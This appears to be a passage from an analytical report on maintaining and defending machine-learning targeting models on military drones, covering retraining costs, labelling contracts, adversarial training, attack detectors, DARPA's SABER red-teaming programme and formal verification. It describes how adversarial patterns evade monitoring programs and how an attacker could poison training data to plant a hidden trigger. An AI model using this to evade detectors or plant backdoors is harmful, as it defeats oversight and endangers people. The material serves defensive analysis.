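The time needed to notice that an enemy has changed its camouflage can matter more than the time needed to retrain the model. If the enemy changes its camouflage every C days, and it takes R days in total to notice the change, develop a fix and distribute it, the model is out of date R/C of the time. For example, if the camouflage changes every 60 days and it takes 30 days to notice, 10 to develop a fix and 1 to distribute it, the model is out of date 68% of the time. Developing the fix in 1 day instead of 10 lowers this to 53%, while noticing in 5 days instead of 30 lowers it to 27%.

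False alarms are easy to notice because an analyst can see that the detector has marked a haystack. Misses are harder to notice because someone has to learn from another source that a vehicle was there. Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of vehicles and a new kind of camouflage net raises this to 40%. A team that checks the detector against 20 known vehicles a day will see about 8 misses instead of 2. At the normal miss rate, 8 or more misses would occur on fewer than one day in 2,000, so the team can report a problem on the first day. If it can confirm only two vehicles a day, gathering the same evidence takes ten days.

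Strike drones make keeping a model accurate harder because they destroy themselves. The crew can record the video until the link fails, but terminal guidance is most useful after that point. Unless a second drone is filming, the crew may not know whether the drone lost its lock on the target, the warhead failed or the target moved.

If engineers save only the clips in which the model detected something, the new training set will leave out the vehicles it missed, so someone has to search the other footage too. Ukraine has plenty of raw material, since the sources behind its Delta system supply tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day.

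Labelling then takes many hours. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, most of them nearly identical. If engineers keep one frame per second and a person needs a minute to mark each frame, the hour of video takes 60 hours to label. At $20 an hour, that costs $1,200, excluding the cost of checking the labels. At the same rate of one minute per image, the more than 4 million labelled images used for Maven would take one person about 33 working years.

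Retraining may take only a night, as Maven's team showed in 2022. Engineers usually mix old pictures with the new ones, because a network retrained only on snowy scenes can become worse at recognising vehicles on grass.

For this reason, the team has to retest the model on old conditions as well as new ones. An update might raise accuracy on snow from 30% to 80% but lower it on grass from 90% to 85%, which would help in January but make the model less accurate in June. Detecting a five-point loss takes a large test set. If the true accuracy is 90%, a test on 100 pictures can easily be off by 6 points in either direction, while the margin with 1,000 pictures is about 2 points. At that size, testing ten combinations of season, terrain and camera would take 10,000 labelled pictures, none of which the engineers could use for training.

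The test also has to be as difficult as the real task. Researchers have classified vehicles with more than 99% accuracy in the radar images RAND used, when each image was cropped around a single vehicle. RAND's detector, which first had to find the vehicles in a larger scene, scored a mAP of 57%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the first number would expect too much.

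An updated model can reach devices within hours only if they are connected, as Zvook's microphone stations are. A force with 2,000 drones in storage must either unpack them to load the new model or keep using the old one until the stock runs out. At five minutes per drone, loading the new weights takes about 167 hours of work. Each update also gives an attacker who has compromised the update server another chance to spread a harmful file.

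### What the United States pays

The clearest public prices come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images and took over much of Maven. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists three relevant awards.

| Contract | What it pays for | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven labelling bridge, Scale AI, July 2024 | Labels for Maven | $24 million | 1 year |
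| Sequoia, Enabled Intelligence, September 2025 | Labels for Maven and other programmes | Up to $708.3 million | Up to 7 years |
| Canyonlands, ECS Federal, September 2025 | Delivering models, with cloud services and field hardware | Up to $104.3 million | 1 year |

Sequoia, the best-known military data labeling contract, runs for three years, with an option for four more (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). Its $708.3 million value is the most that agencies may order. Over seven years, that ceiling averages about $101 million a year.

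The Sequoia contract also covers much more than drones. When it invited bids, NGA (2024) called Sequoia its largest labelling effort to date and listed language processing and automating business processes among its uses. The Scale AI contract, which came to about $66,000 a day, is a better guide to what Maven's labels cost because it paid only for those labels.

Labels are only part of the cost. OrangeSlices AI's *NGA posts ECS Federal award details for $104M CANYONLANDS GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives Canyonlands a face value of $95.6 million for twelve months, with an unused option making up the rest of the $104 million. The contract pays for AI models, cloud systems for developers and testers, and hardware for running models where networks are poor. Its face value is about four times the price of a year of Maven labels, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the two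 contracts cover different years and perhaps different programmes.

According to Kraus, a Pentagon official paid a start-up $120,000 in about 2017 to train the first model, a demonstration that helped win approval for Maven. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The Scale AI contract cost 200 times as much for one year of labels, though those labels were for a much larger and more capable system.

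None of these figures gives the yearly cost of keeping one drone model accurate. The contract notices don't separate spending on drones from spending on satellites, or new models from the upkeep of old ones, and Maven's budget is classified. The $1.3 billion contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System is also too broad to show this cost, because it pays for a whole platform that combines satellite, drone, radar and other data.

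### How quickly can a new version fly?

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots, shows how fast updates can be under favourable conditions. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year.

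Software changes were also quick in earlier tests, in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch between two programmes' AI pilots in minutes. One team could update its software using data from a flight and fly the new version within hours.

An official from that team credited the aircraft's safety system. Safety pilots sit on board and can switch off the AI at any moment, although they never needed to during the simulated dogfights. Engineers can therefore try a new version without first proving that it is safe in every situation. A drone has no pilot on board, and nobody on the ground can intervene if its link is down. Crashing a cheap drone during testing costs little, so a test range can partly replace the safety pilot. A test range works less well for catching mistakes in choosing targets, which may appear only when civilians or friendly troops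 are nearby.

The number of changed lines is also a weak measure of upkeep. It doesn't reflect how much each change mattered, and it leaves out retraining, which changes a network's weights but not its code. The figure mainly shows that the approval process could handle frequent changes to software that flies an aircraft.

Maven's effort to put its models on drones partly failed, according to Bateman and Manson. The team adapted algorithms that had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks, training them on a large collection of pictures from the Indo-Pacific region, mainly of Chinese ships. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the software was difficult to fit to many different drones, the algorithms arrived late, and some manufacturers said their own algorithms were good enough. Getting the models onto drones seems to have been at least as hard as training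 them.

### Small models and fast updates in Ukraine

The small models on Ukrainian drones also cost less to update because each round of training takes less computing time. CSIS describes companies that start from published computer vision software and train on footage from their own combat flights or from social media. ZIR, for example, trained its detector on open-source data.

The state supplies much of the data. Avengers built what it calls a "universal military data set", labelled by the same rules throughout so that developers can filter it. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its camera, resolution and flight altitude. It then trains its model inside the ministry's protected system, so the sensitive images stay there. This spreads the cost of labelling over many companies and deals with the problem that made the Air Force program fail, where the training pictures came from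 a different sensor and angle.

Foreign companies have to get this experience in other ways. Staff from the American maker Skydio visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new drone.

Using several specialised models also limits the damage an update can do. If the enemy adopts a new winter camouflage, engineers can retrain the winter model and leave the summer one alone. But if every tank gets a new kind of roof cage, engineers may have to retrain and retest all the models. The force also has to make sure that each drone carries the right model.

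The practice is probably faster than the large American contracts, but public evidence doesn't show how much accuracy it preserves. CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain their models against new decoys and camouflage, but it doesn't give the cost of a round of retraining or the accuracy before and after. The week Zvook needs to gather recordings of a new drone is one of the few measured times, but it applies to sound, and changing an engine's noise is harder for the enemy than covering a truck with a net.

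Aero Center avoids part of the problem by leaving the final strike decision to a human operator. Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting is effective in large offensives, when targets are not camouflaged. On a static front, a pilot can look for a truck hidden under a camouflage net and mark it for a tracker. A simple tracker that follows whatever the pilot marks doesn't need retraining each time the enemy changes its nets.

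## What do defences cost, and how much protection do they buy?

Defending a machine learning model helps only when an enemy attacks it, but the defence usually has drawbacks on every flight. It may make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, slow the drone's computer, add weight or take up engineers' time.

A simple formula shows when such a trade is worthwhile. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by g percentage points on ordinary pictures and raises it by b points on attacked ones. Average accuracy improves only if the share of attacked pictures is greater than

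g / (g + b)

For example, a defence that costs 5 points and gains 20 pays off only if more than one picture in five contains an attack.

By this measure, several defences look expensive in published tests. Alarms that catch most simple attacks do much worse against attacks designed to evade them. The ordinary software around the model is easier to protect, because engineers can prove mathematically that some kinds of failure are impossible.

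### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, engineers train a model on attacked pictures with the correct labels. For each picture x, the training program looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the model's error L the most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise

average over all pictures of: max L(x + δ), with the size of δ at most ε

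The program has to search for new changes in every training round, because updating the network's weights also changes its weaknesses. If the search takes ten steps, each about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. An eight-hour retraining job would then take about 88 hours, or more than three and a half days. The finished network is no larger than before, so the drone needs no extra computing power and carries no extra weight.

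Defences can substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures that RAND also used. With ordinary training, their larger network got about 95% of unaltered pictures right, but only about 4% under a strong white-box attack. With adversarial training, it got 87% and 46%. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by 42, so overall accuracy would be the same with either kind of training if 16% of pictures contained an attack.

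An armed force might accept the defence even if a smaller share of pictures is attacked, because the vehicles an enemy bothers to disguise are probably the important ones. If an attacked picture matters ten times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 2%.

However, the attacker in that experiment could change every pixel. Printed patterns mostly failed from surveillance heights, so the defence would probably help less in the field, but it would still reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Engineers can instead train the model on a specific trick after the enemy has used it, as RAND did with the radar reflectors. Zhang and colleagues write that updating a model against a known attack is often trivial, and that an attack may therefore work only once if the defenders discover it.

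Fewer defences are available for the trackers used in terminal guidance. Xie and colleagues, the FlyTrap team, know of no adversarial training designed for single-object trackers. Existing methods mostly protect against wrong class labels, but a tracker fails by misplacing the box around its target.

### More sensors and more image sizes

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, because a pattern printed to fool a camera has no effect on radar. They consider a system that finds targets with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, but they did not test this defence.

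The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the software combines their results. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Each of three sensors, one of them a camera, normally finds 90% of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes. An attack on the camera cuts its detection rate to 10%.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Found, no attack | Found, camera fooled | False alarms |
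|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detects it | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| At least two sensors detect it | 97% | 83% | 0.7% |
| Any sensor detects it | 99.9% | 99% | 14% |

A majority vote is a weaker compromise than it looks, because real sensors often fail together. Fog, for example, affects both ordinary and thermal cameras. In the fatal Uber crash, two of the test car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

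Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software instead keep a record of every object and match new detections to that record, even when an object's label changes. Uber later changed its software to use a tracked object's earlier positions, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. This kind of change requires programming and testing but no extra hardware on the aircraft.

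Extra sensors add to the price and weight of every drone. A thermal camera with an assumed price of $200 would raise the price of a $300 Molniya by two thirds and that of a $50,000 Lancet by 0.4%. A radar would probably be impractical on the Molniya. Combining sensors is therefore more practical for large surveillance aircraft, or networks that collect data from several such aircraft, than for cheap strike drones.

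RAND's other suggestion uses only the camera. The software makes larger or smaller copies of each picture, runs a detector on all of them and combines the results. A pattern that misleads the detector at one size may fail at another.

The computing cost follows from the number of pixels. A copy at half the width and height has a quarter as many pixels, and one at a quarter of the width and height has a sixteenth. Running the detector on the original and both copies takes

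1 + 1/4 + 1/16 ≈ 1.31

times the work. That is a modest increase, but a truck 40 pixels long is only 10 pixels long in the smallest copy, where the detector may miss it anyway. Enlarging the picture to twice its width and height takes four times the work and adds no detail that the camera failed to record.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate model for each target size, which means retraining and retesting several models. If that costs too much, they recommend one model that can recognise targets at the smallest possible size. An enemy would then need a much larger pattern to fool it.

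Xie and colleagues are less optimistic about defences that alter the picture. They consider these defences ineffective against a strong version of a method in which the attacker resizes, rotates and recolours a pattern many times while designing it, and keeps whatever works on average. RAND had made one of its own patches robust to changes in size, yet its patches stopped working above about 100 feet. The two findings are compatible if distance protects the detector mainly by removing the pattern's detail. Resizing the picture may then add little protection at close range, where the detail remains.

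### Scrambled pictures and spare models

RAND tested two other defences on the small CIFAR-10 network from its experiment on attackers' knowledge. The first rearranged the pixels of each picture in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model.

But a convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling moves those pixels apart. Zhang and colleagues report that the network's accuracy fell by 20%. They don't say whether this means 20 percentage points (from 73% to 53%) or a fifth of its accuracy (from 73% to about 58%).

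They also give no figure for the shuffled network's accuracy under attack. An unprotected network got 18% of pictures right under a black-box attack. Even on the generous assumption that attacks had no effect on the shuffled network, its overall accuracy would only match the unprotected network's when 27% to 36% of pictures contained an attack. An object detector might lose more accuracy than this network did, because it also has to locate the vehicle in the picture.

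The shuffling pattern also works like an encryption key. The drone needs it to use the model, so an enemy who captures the drone may be able to recover the pattern.

The second defence was to keep spare models. Engineers split the training data into parts, train an independent model on each and put only one into service. If they have good reason to believe that an enemy has stolen that model, they replace it with a spare. The thief then has the weights of a model that no drone uses any more, and must rely on attacks developed on that model transferring to the new one.

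RAND trained three models, each on a third of the pictures, and attacked them without knowing their weights. The weakness of dividing the pictures this way is that each model learns from less data.

| Situation | Accuracy with one model | Accuracy with three smaller training sets |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows nothing about the model | 18% | 10–12% |
| The attacker has stolen the weights in use | 8% | 10–12%, after switching to a spare |

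The lower right-hand figure is based on the assumption that switching to a spare turns the attack back into an ordinary black-box attack, as Zhang and colleagues intend. If it does, the spares gain two to four points after a theft but lose six to eight points the rest of the time. They therefore give a net benefit only if the enemy has the stolen weights for more than about 60% to 80% of the period in which it attacks. RAND likewise advises that spares may make sense only when the model is very likely to be stolen.

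The comparison covers only attacked pictures. Models trained on a third of the data would probably also be less accurate on ordinary ones. The engineers still have to test every spare and detect any theft.

RAND's other results suggest that a spare network with a different design, trained on all the data, might do better. An attacker who had the training data but guessed the network's design wrongly reduced the network's accuracy to 16%. A thief attacking the spare would be in roughly the same position, though RAND did not test such a spare, so the figure is only a guide. The force would pay for a second design and a second round of training, but it wouldn't have to divide its training pictures.

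Combining neural networks with older, hand-coded image analysis might also make attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a subject for research, but caution that some studies have found the hand-coded methods vulnerable too.

### Alarms and false alarms

A force can also leave the model unchanged and add a second program that raises an alarm when the model's output looks wrong. Xie and colleagues tested three such programs against FlyTrap, their umbrella pattern, which shrinks a tracker's box so that the drone flies closer.

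PercepGuard uses the last ten boxes to estimate what kind of object moves and changes size in that way. If the drone is following a person and the estimate isn't "pedestrian", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

VOGUES runs an object detector and a program that estimates the person's pose. It raises an alarm if the sequence of poses looks unnatural, or if the detector's box and the tracker's box overlap too little. The measure of overlap is

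area that both boxes cover / total area that the two boxes cover

and the limit is 0.5. Suppose the tracker's box shrinks to half the person's width and height, while the detector still finds the whole person. The overlap is then 0.25, so the alarm goes off. To avoid this, the umbrella has to fool the detector as well as the tracker.

The researchers tested a plain pattern and patterns designed to evade each program. PercepGuard detected 60.7% of the plain attacks but only 2.8% of the evasive ones. VOGUES detected 88.8% of the plain attacks and 52.4% of the evasive ones. VOGUES's detection rate for evasive patterns ranged from 32.4% to 77.9%, depending on the tracker under attack.

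Evading the defences did little to weaken the attack. Against the MixFormer tracker, the pattern's score for shrinking the box fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when it also had to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4% when it had to evade VOGUES. Against another tracker, the evasive patterns scored higher than the plain one. Intrusion detectors for drones showed a similar weakness in the tests described earlier.

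VisionGuard, the third program, predicts the drone's movement and raises an alarm when the real movement differs too much. In a simulator, FlyTrap evaded it at every setting, even those at which normal tracking set off the alarm, probably because the umbrella produces a smooth, steady error that makes the drone's movement look normal. The test included only one attacked flight and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

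The original VOGUES might do better than the version the FlyTrap team tested. Its developers built it to track many objects at once and had not released one of its parts, so the team adapted the program and rebuilt the missing part.

VOGUES also raised a false alarm in 66.3% of cases when the person being tracked carried an ordinary umbrella, compared with 3.7% during normal tracking. The trackers could mostly cope with ordinary umbrellas, so these alarms would have interrupted drones that were working properly.

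If one umbrella in 100 carried the plain FlyTrap pattern, VOGUES would raise about 89 correct alarms and 6,564 false ones per 10,000 umbrellas, so about one alarm in 75 would be for an attack. VOGUES raises an alarm less often for the evasive pattern than for a harmless umbrella, so if attackers used that pattern instead, an alarm would be slight evidence that the umbrella is harmless.

False alarms cause harm however the drone responds. If it abandons its attack, the force loses a good strike and perhaps the drone. It can't check with the pilot when the link is jammed. And if crews learn to ignore the alarm, the force has paid for the program and the computing time but gets no protection from them.

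The formula at the start of this section also applies to alarms. Suppose a drone aborts its mission whenever the alarm goes off, and aborting wrongly costs as much as stopping an attack saves. If the alarm has a false alarm rate F and catches a share T of attacks, it breaks even when attacks make up F / (F + T) of cases.

| Program and attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Break-even share of attacks |
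|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, plain pattern | 60.7% | 0.7% | 1% |
| PercepGuard, evasive pattern | 2.8% | 0.7% | 20% |
| VOGUES, plain pattern | 88.8% | 3.7% | 4% |
| VOGUES, evasive pattern | 52.4% | 3.7% | 7% |
| VOGUES, evasive pattern, everyone has an umbrella | 52.4% | 66.3% | 56% |

The last row may be closest to battlefield conditions. Soldiers and vehicles there often carry nets, branches, cages and tarpaulins, which are unusual inputs for a program but aren't meant to fool it. Engineers could include such objects when they tune the alarm, but they would have to collect and label more pictures.

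Another possible defence is to clean each frame before the tracker uses it. Researchers have built such a method, but it repeats a slow calculation for every frame, and Xie and colleagues consider it impractical on a drone in flight. If a tracker normally handles 20 frames a second and cleaning one frame takes as long as tracking 20, the tracker would handle about one frame a second. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would then travel about 20 metres between processed frames.

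### SABER: attacking the whole system

Most of these results come from small pictures, recorded video or simulations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has started a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to test complete military systems under more realistic conditions. The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks therefore remain largely unknown.

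A DARPA programme aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with four stages. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the first stage lasts four months and each of the two exercises lasts nine, which leaves two months for the final stage.

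| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Planning and preparation |
| 5–13 | Attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle |
| 14–22 | Attacks on a drone with rotors |
| 23–24 | Reviewing results and writing down methods |

The red team may combine four kinds of attack: physical changes to the scene, inputs designed to fool the model, hacking, and electronic warfare such as jamming. The programme manager's presentation to possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), argues that no earlier work had combined all four. In a combined attack on a drone, attackers might hack a database and plant a hidden trigger in the training images. Months later, they could jam the pilot's link, forcing the drone to rely on its model, and display the trigger beside the target.

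A force can protect its machine learning model and still be open to attack by other routes. Nathaniel Bastian told SIGNAL Media that people had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the links between them.

Each exercise includes four experiments of at least a week. The organisers will vary what the attackers know, from full access to almost none. Bastian scores the red team with

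R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T the time needed to create the attack, C its cost, and the three θs are weights that add up to one. If a drone normally completes 80% of its missions and completes 40% under attack, P is 0.5. The final experiment's goal is a score 40% above the first one's.

For the drone exercise, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would give the red team a better score for causing fewer failures, so the intended measure is presumably the success rate under attack. Including time and cost is still a good idea, because an attack that ruins a mission but takes a year to prepare is a smaller threat than one that a crew can improvise in an afternoon.

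SABER will reveal less about the price of defences than about attacks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks. The programme also excludes ordinary hacking and jamming that don't affect the AI, so its results may show how much damage attacks on the model can do, but not whether plain jamming would have been cheaper.

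The known contracts are small. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official award notice, lists a $3,888,370 award to the defence company BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. The agency agreed to reimburse the company's costs instead of setting a fixed price, partly because there was little or no past data for estimating the work. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a second contract, worth $4 million over two years. The two contracts total about $7.9 million, a third of the price of one year of labels for Maven.

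The full programme costs more than that. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted that more contracts might follow, and the government also has to pay for test sites, its own attackers and the teams that supply the vehicles. DARPA does not seem to have published a total budget.

It had asked for proposals by 6 May 2025 and then moved the deadline to 3 June, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). The drone exercise should run from about March to November 2027 if the 24 months began with BAE's contract, or start in June 2027 if they began with Kitware's.

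No results from the exercises seem to be public yet. Participants need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so much of what the red team finds may stay secret. Outsiders may not learn of a weakness until the armed forces change how they buy or use a system.

### What a proof about software can guarantee

Ordinary software allows formal verification, a stronger kind of defence than any of those above. It begins with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must never do. Engineers then write a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step.

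Testing can't cover every possible input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Engineers used formal methods to rebuild key parts of the software on Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. In 2015, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) gave a red team six weeks to attack it. The attackers started with access to part of the helicopter's computer system but could not reach the flight controls from there.

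The new design relied partly on seL4, a verified kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can reach which parts of the computer. With a verified kernel, an attacker who breaks into the camera software stays confined to it. This is particularly useful on a drone that uses deep learning, because the vision system adds a lot of code that engineers have not verified.

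Software verification has traditionally been very expensive. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines per person-year. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that work would cost $4 million, or $400 per drone if spread across 10,000 drones. But seL4 is open source, so a drone maker can use it without paying for that work again, and has to verify only its own critical code.

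AI models can now write computer-checked proofs, which could lower this cost. Users don't have to trust the AI, because a computer checks each step of the proof. Someone still has to make sure that the specification describes the right behaviour.

A proof can also cover less than the one for seL4, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. For example, engineers might prove only that a camera driver can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. That would still be valuable for a drone, because attackers often use memory errors to break into computers.

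Formal verification won't show that a model recognises a tank. To prove that, engineers would need a specification such as this:

for every picture x that shows a tank, the model's output is "tank"

Developers train machine learning models on examples because they can't write an exact definition of "a picture that shows a tank" that covers every angle, camouflage net and snowfall. A proof can establish that the computer multiplies the weights and pixel values correctly, but the model may still classify a tank as a haystack.

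Engineers can prove a more limited property of the model itself, known as certified robustness. For one particular picture x, they show that

model(x + δ) = model(x) for every change δ of size at most ε

No attack within that limit can then change the answer for that picture, so if the original answer was wrong, it stays wrong. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as mud on the vehicle or a new camera angle, and Xie and colleagues know of no certified defence made for single-object trackers.

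Verified software on the connection between the vision computer and the flight controls has the same limit. It can block malformed steering commands, but when an umbrella fools the tracker, the tracker sends a properly formed command to fly forward, and the software lets it through.

Engineers can still place verified limits on what those commands may do. A small program could block any command that would take the drone outside an area chosen before the flight, whatever the model outputs. This rule is easy to state exactly because it depends on coordinates, not on the content of a picture. However, it needs a reliable position, which is hard to get when the enemy jams or fakes satellite signals, and it would also stop the drone from following a real target out of that area.

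## Do more valuable capabilities attract more attacks?

The protection a capability needs depends partly on how often enemies attack it. All else equal, a more valuable capability is a more attractive target. But owners usually guard valuable things better, which can cancel this effect.

Hackers and spies target drone makers, but there is little public evidence that machine learning is the reason. Shared software is probably the bigger concern, because when thousands of cheap drones run the same program, one flaw in it can be a better target than an expensive aircraft.

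### When an attack is worth its cost

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, brings the attacker a gain of V if it succeeds, and costs c either way. It is worthwhile on average if

pV > c

An attacker who can afford only one attack should choose the target with the largest pV − c. If two capabilities are equally hard and equally expensive to attack, the attacker should choose the one with the higher V.

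V is the value to the attacker, which may be largely unrelated to what the owner paid. The cost c includes staff, equipment, time, and risks such as retaliation.

The owner can lower p and raise c by adding protection. If a targeting system doubles in value and the added protection halves p, pV stays the same. If the protection also makes an attack more expensive, the system becomes less attractive to attackers. It may become more attractive if the owner adds less protection than this.

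The answer also depends on whether "more attacks" means more attempts or more successes. A more valuable target could attract ten times as many attempts as a less valuable one and still suffer fewer successful attacks. For example, a hundred attempts with a 1% chance of success each produce one success on average, while ten attempts with a 30% chance each produce three.

Machine learning raises some of these numbers and lowers others. If terminal guidance triples a drone's successful strikes, as some Ukrainian interviewees reported, the enemy gains more by stopping that drone. But the same software lowers p for a jammer. If every drone carries the same model, an attack on that model has a much larger V than an attack on any single drone.

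### One aircraft or 50,000 drones

The example below compares an attack on a large aircraft with an attack on a software flaw that 50,000 small drones share. The flaw lets the attacker disable 30% of them. All the numbers are invented.

| | One $30 million aircraft | 50,000 drones at $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful attack, V | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Chance of success, p | 0.01 | 0.5 |
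| Expected gain, pV | $0.3 million | $3.75 million |
| Cost of the attack, c | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected result, pV − c | −$0.7 million | +$3.65 million |

The aircraft costs 60,000 times as much as one drone, but an attacker who targets it loses money on average. The total value that a single flaw puts at risk can matter more than the price of each aircraft.

The result depends heavily on the success rate, p. The attack on the aircraft would break even at a success rate of 3.3%, and the attack on the drones at 1.3%. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of either rate for a real military system, so the example shows what is possible but may not be typical.

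Price is also a rough measure of V. If one in ten of the disabled drones would have destroyed a $100,000 truck, the attacker saves $150 million worth of trucks, 20 times the price of the drones. But if the drones are in storage and engineers fix the flaw within a week, the attacker gains only a short delay.

Dividing the fleet among several models gives only limited protection. Suppose the force uses five models with unrelated flaws, each on 10,000 drones. An attack on one model then has an expected gain of $750,000, still far more than its $100,000 cost. An attacker who can afford all five attacks expects to disable 7,500 drones, the same number as with a single model.

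Using several models reduces the chance of losing 15,000 drones at once from 50% to about 3% (0.5⁵). However, the force would need at least 38 models to make each attack unprofitable. At the illustrative fixed cost of $1 million per model used earlier, they would cost more than the $25 million fleet. Using several models is therefore better for reducing the risk of a disastrous loss than for deterring attacks, and it is less effective if an attack that works on one model also works on the others.

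The same logic applies to ordinary software, as in the hack of Russia's "1001" drone firmware described earlier. More than 400 service centres installed the firmware, according to Shakirov, so each handled only one or two drones a day. Stopping one centre would have had little effect, but the hackers interrupted work at all of them by shutting down the servers.

Shakirov thinks the Russian developers kept the firmware off public download sites partly to keep it from Ukraine. This made every service centre depend on the same servers, which seems to have made those servers a better target for sabotage.

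### What a good defender does to the pattern

Researchers have studied how to divide protection among several targets, mostly with terrorism in mind. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009), the defender spends first and the attacker then chooses where to strike. The defender's best plan is to make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible.

Suppose the enemy values a training server at $10 million, a drone factory at $5 million and a depot at $1 million. With enough money, the defender can bring the enemy's expected gain down to $1 million everywhere:

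| Target | Value to the attacker | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training server | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Factory | $5 million | 20% | $1 million |
| Depot | $1 million | 100% | $1 million |

The depot gets no protection, and the server gets the most. If the attacks cost the same, the attacker has no reason to prefer one target over another. Powell finds that the attacker will then choose, from these equally attractive sites, the one where an attack would harm the defender least. The defender can bring this about by guarding the other sites very slightly better.

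Even if value strongly influences attackers, the most valuable systems may suffer no more attacks than others because their owners spent effectively on defence. Similar attack counts would therefore not prove that attackers ignore value.

The plan requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops that assumption. In its model, the attacker sees all the defences, but the defender can only guess how much the attacker values each target. One result is that a target can be too secure, because protecting it may push the attacker towards something more important.

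Suppose an owner has a depot and a server. A successful attack would cost the owner $2 million at the depot or $10 million at the server. An attack on the depot would succeed 5% of the time and an attack on the server 30% of the time, and the owner can't make the server any safer. The owner thinks there is an equal chance that the attacker values the depot as much as the server or only half as much. In both cases, the attacker chooses the server, and the owner's expected loss is $3 million.

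Now suppose the owner relaxes security at the depot until an attack there would succeed 40% of the time. An attacker who values the two equally switches to the depot, while one who values it half as much stays with the server. The expected loss is

0.5 × 0.4 × $2 million + 0.5 × 0.3 × $10 million = $1.9 million

which is $1.1 million less than before.

Leaving some targets weaker on purpose works only if the attacker strikes once. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an earlier summary of the same model, justifies this assumption by suggesting that one attack might use up the attacker's resources or lead to the attacker's capture. That may be true of a terrorist cell, but an army at war can attack the depot and the server on the same day. In that case, relaxing security at the depot raises the expected loss from $3.1 million to $3.8 million, so a force at war should probably ignore the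 advice.

Defending against one kind of attack can lead attackers to switch to another. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists carried out fewer hijackings and more kidnappings. Similarly, an enemy who can no longer jam a drone may put more effort into finding its crew.

### Safety in numbers, except for software

Bier's summary also explains why small targets can be safe without any protection. If there are N identical targets and one attack, each has a 1/N chance of being hit. As N grows, protecting each target costs about the same but prevents less damage on average, and eventually the best choice is to protect none of them. Bier gives the example of a country with one large water system and many small ones. Even if the attacker is just as willing to hit a small system as the large one, any particular small system is unlikely to be hit.

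Cheap drones are protected against bullets and nets by their numbers. An enemy who shoots down one drone in a fleet of 50,000 still faces 49,999, so armouring each one would make little sense. Numbers don't protect drones that share software, because a single flaw in the code can affect all of them. The fleet therefore becomes a more valuable target for someone looking for such a flaw with every drone the force buys.

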